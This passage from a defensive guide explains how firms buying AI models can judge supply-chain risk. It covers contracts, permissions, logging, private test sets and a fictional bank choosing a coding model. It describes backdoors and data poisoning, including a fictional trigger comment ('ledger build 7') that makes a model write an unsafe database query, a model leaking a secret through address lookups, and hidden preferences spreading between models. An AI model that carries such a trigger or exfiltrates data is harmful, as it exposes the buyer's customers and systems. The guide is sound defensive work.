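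The contract should list the firms that supply data, label it or host the model, and require the vendor to send an update when the list changes. If an attack on one of these firms is reported, the buyer can then see at once that it might be affected.

Audit rights are harder to get. A frontier vendor is unlikely to let thousands of customers inspect its training cluster, and the visits would create a security risk. A more realistic clause gives every customer the results of an annual test by an independent assessor. The clause should specify what the assessor tries to alter, such as a dataset, a checkpoint and a file about to be deployed to the servers.

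Finally, the buyer needs to be able to leave the vendor. According to Constantin, DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost at once. A right to leave with 30 days' notice is of little use if switching takes six months. The buyer should keep its prompts, test cases and fine-tuning data in a form that works with other models, and practise the switch once.

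Companies that download weights also need an exit plan. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Step 6: Limit the damage

A buyer can take these measures whatever the vendor said, and they can help protect against a backdoor that nobody has discovered. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. According to Uren, DoorDash also checks the hashes of model files and allows only secure file formats.

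Permissions come first because they limit the harm even when every check fails. An agent that fixes bugs may need to read one code repository and run tests in an isolated environment. It doesn't need passwords for live systems or unrestricted internet access, including the address lookups that Haryati and Zychlinski's model used to leak a secret.

Somebody should review the model's output before it takes effect. If a code scanner catches 80% of planted flaws and a human reviewer catches half of the rest, one in ten still gets through (0.2 × 0.5). The share is probably higher for subtle flaws, which both are likely to miss. Narrow permissions also help. If the finished program uses a database account that can read only one table, an unsafe query exposes only that table.

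The agencies recommend monitoring for unusual outputs that might indicate a backdoor. Logs are at least as useful after someone finds one. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, after the vendor found the poisoning, nobody could tell which code was safe. A buyer that had recorded which model version wrote each piece of code could at least list what to recheck.

A second model can check the first one's work, or replace the first if the buyer has to drop it. The agencies suggest comparing the outputs of several models so that a compromised one stands out, though they note that this may be impractical for lower-risk uses. Comparison works poorly for code, because two sound models will write the same program differently. Using the second model to review the first one's code for flaws is more promising.

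The second model should come from a different developer, but even then the two may share suppliers or training data. Rival vendors share labelling firms. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports an assessment by US agencies that six leading Chinese developers ran industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, or train on their outputs. Nobody has shown that a backdoor spread through distillation in practice, but in the Phantom Transfer experiments a hidden preference passed between unrelated models through generated text.

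### Step 7: Reassess when something changes

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to keep a registry of approved model versions and to test each new version before using it. The buyer returns to step 2 for each new version, since the base model and suppliers may have changed. The vendor can save both sides some work by stating which of its earlier answers have changed.

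Some important changes happen on the buyer's side. For example, if a company gives its chatbot a tool for sending email, the worst case from step 1 gets worse even though the weights are the same.

To detect changes that the vendor didn't announce, the buyer can regularly rerun a private set of tasks from its own work. If a change affects 1% of such tasks, a set of 500 has about a 99% chance of including at least one affected task (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the buyer first has to measure the normal variation. Like any fixed test, this one will miss a backdoor unless a task happens to contain the trigger. The agencies also warn that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data.

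### Adapting the steps to the buyer

| | API customer | Buyer of a finished product | Buyer who downloads weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing | Confirm who trained the model and which cloud serves it | List every model inside the product | Follow the file back through fine-tunes and merges to the original publisher |
| Whom to ask | The vendor | The maker, which may have to pass questions on | Often nobody, so the publisher's documents have to do |
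| Own checks | Private tasks and logs | The same, run on the whole product | Also hashes, malware and backdoor scans, and comparison with a base model |
| Contract priority | Fixed versions and notice of changes | Named models, and a duty to pass on the original vendor's warnings | Terms with any firm that hosts or fine-tunes the model |
| When to reassess | The vendor announces a change, or the private tasks reveal one | The maker switches models or edits its instructions | The buyer replaces or converts the file, or the publisher issues a warning |

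The buyer of a finished product is furthest from the model's developer. The product's maker can't pass on incident reports it never receives, so the buyer should ask whether the maker's contract requires the developer to report incidents.

A company that downloads weights may have no contract with the developer. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. If Alibaba found a fault in the weights, it would have no contractual duty to tell Airbnb. A company without a contract should assign someone to follow the developer's announcements.

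### A bank chooses a coding model

Suppose a bank wants an AI model to help 300 programmers maintain its payment software. It could use Calder AI's API to call Calder 3, the fictional model from the section on SOC 2 reports. Calder 3's training data contains the "ledger build 7" files, though neither Calder nor the bank knows this. Or the bank could use its own servers to run Tern, a fictional coding product that a small software firm built on open weights.

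In the worst case, either model could write an unsafe database query into the payment software, and an outsider could use it to read customers' accounts. The bank decides to give neither model access to live systems. It sets "document" as the minimum grade for every question and requires a higher grade for how the weights are protected on the servers.

Calder confirms that it trained its own model. Tern's sales team first describes a "proprietary model". When the bank asks which weights Tern started from, Tern names a Chinese open-weight model that it fine-tuned on code. It adds that short requests go to a smaller model from another developer, and the bank has to assess that model separately. For Tern, the table shows the grades for the main model.

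| Question | Calder 3 through the API | Tern on the bank's servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of training data | Document: a summary for each stage | Document for Tern's fine-tuning; almost nothing for the base model |
| Labelling firms | Document: a confidential list | Document for Tern's fine-tuning; nothing for the base model |
| Approval of training changes | Assertion | Document for Tern's fine-tuning; nothing for the base model |
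| Are the served weights the approved ones? | Assertion | Bank's own check: hashes |
| Backdoor testing | Document: Calder's account of its tests | Bank's own check: a scan, and a comparison with the base model |

Tern does better than Calder on everything that happened after the Chinese developer published the weights, but much worse on everything before. The comparison with the base model might reveal something that Tern or an intruder added, but not a backdoor from the original training. Calder is responsible for the whole pipeline and can answer questions about it, but the bank has no evidence beyond Calder's word on two important points.

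The bank goes back to Calder with those two points. Calder won't allow an inspection of its training cluster, but it shows the bank's security team the approval log for a week the bank picks, which raises that answer to "document". It also agrees to keep the model version unchanged for a year, notify the bank of incidents at its data suppliers, and have an outside party test whether its servers reject an altered file. The test is six months away, so a named executive accepts the gap in writing until then.

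The bank chooses Calder, partly because it has few people who could run a large model for all 300 programmers. It keeps Tern as a second model to check Calder's code for flaws and take over if necessary. Another reason for the choice is that the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress adopted such a ban and applied it to payments, a bank that relied on Tern would have to replace it. A bank with a strong AI team and less concern about future rules could reasonably make Tern its main model.

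This process does not reveal the poisoned files. Some months later, a programmer copies in an open-source file where the attacker has planted the comment "ledger build 7", and Calder 3 writes the unsafe query. The bank's code scanner flags it. When Calder learns about the break-in at its contractor, it has to tell the bank, which uses its logs to find and recheck all the database code that Calder 3 wrote. If the attacker had chosen a subtler flaw, the scanner and reviewers might well have missed it, and Calder's notice could have been the bank's first warning.

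### Three objections

The joint guidance is written for large organisations, infrastructure operators and governments. A small company has less bargaining power, and a frontier vendor may offer it only standard terms, which would rule out most of step 5 and weaken step 3. The company can still decide what the model may do, restrict its permissions, review its output and keep a list of test tasks without the vendor's help.

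Small buyers can also look for leverage elsewhere. The maker of a niche product may care a lot about one customer, even if the frontier vendor behind it doesn't. A trade association can send one set of questions for all its members. Any buyer can also switch to a competitor. In a workshop run by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of participants said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. The survey had 18 responses, so that is probably five people, which shows only that some organisations do switch.

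Vendors have a better case when they object that answering would help attackers. A vendor shouldn't publish its poison filter's rules or the names of engineers who can edit checkpoints. But a buyer can grade the answer using the number of accounts with write access, the date of the last review and the result of a test, which reveal much less to an attacker.

A vendor has some reason to keep the names of its labelling firms secret, since an attacker could use the list to choose targets. But a determined attacker could probably find the names anyway, because reporters have already named several firms and the firms recruit openly. The vendor can reasonably require a confidentiality agreement before sharing the list, or let an independent assessor see it and report on how the vendor checks those firms. If the vendor lets no outsider see any evidence, the buyer should grade its answer as an assertion,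 even if the reason for secrecy is good.

Questionnaires also favor vendors that write well, and any vendor can now have an AI model draft polished replies to hundreds of questions. Grading helps because an assertion is graded as an assertion, however well it is written. Documents can mislead too, and a vendor that knows which records a buyer will request can prepare them, so the buyer should choose the sample. In a live call, the buyer can pick one batch of training data and ask the engineers to show who supplied it, who approved it and which checkpoint first used it. The engineers may need to hide the contents, and the exercise can't show that the batch was clean, but it is hard to do convincingly without real records.
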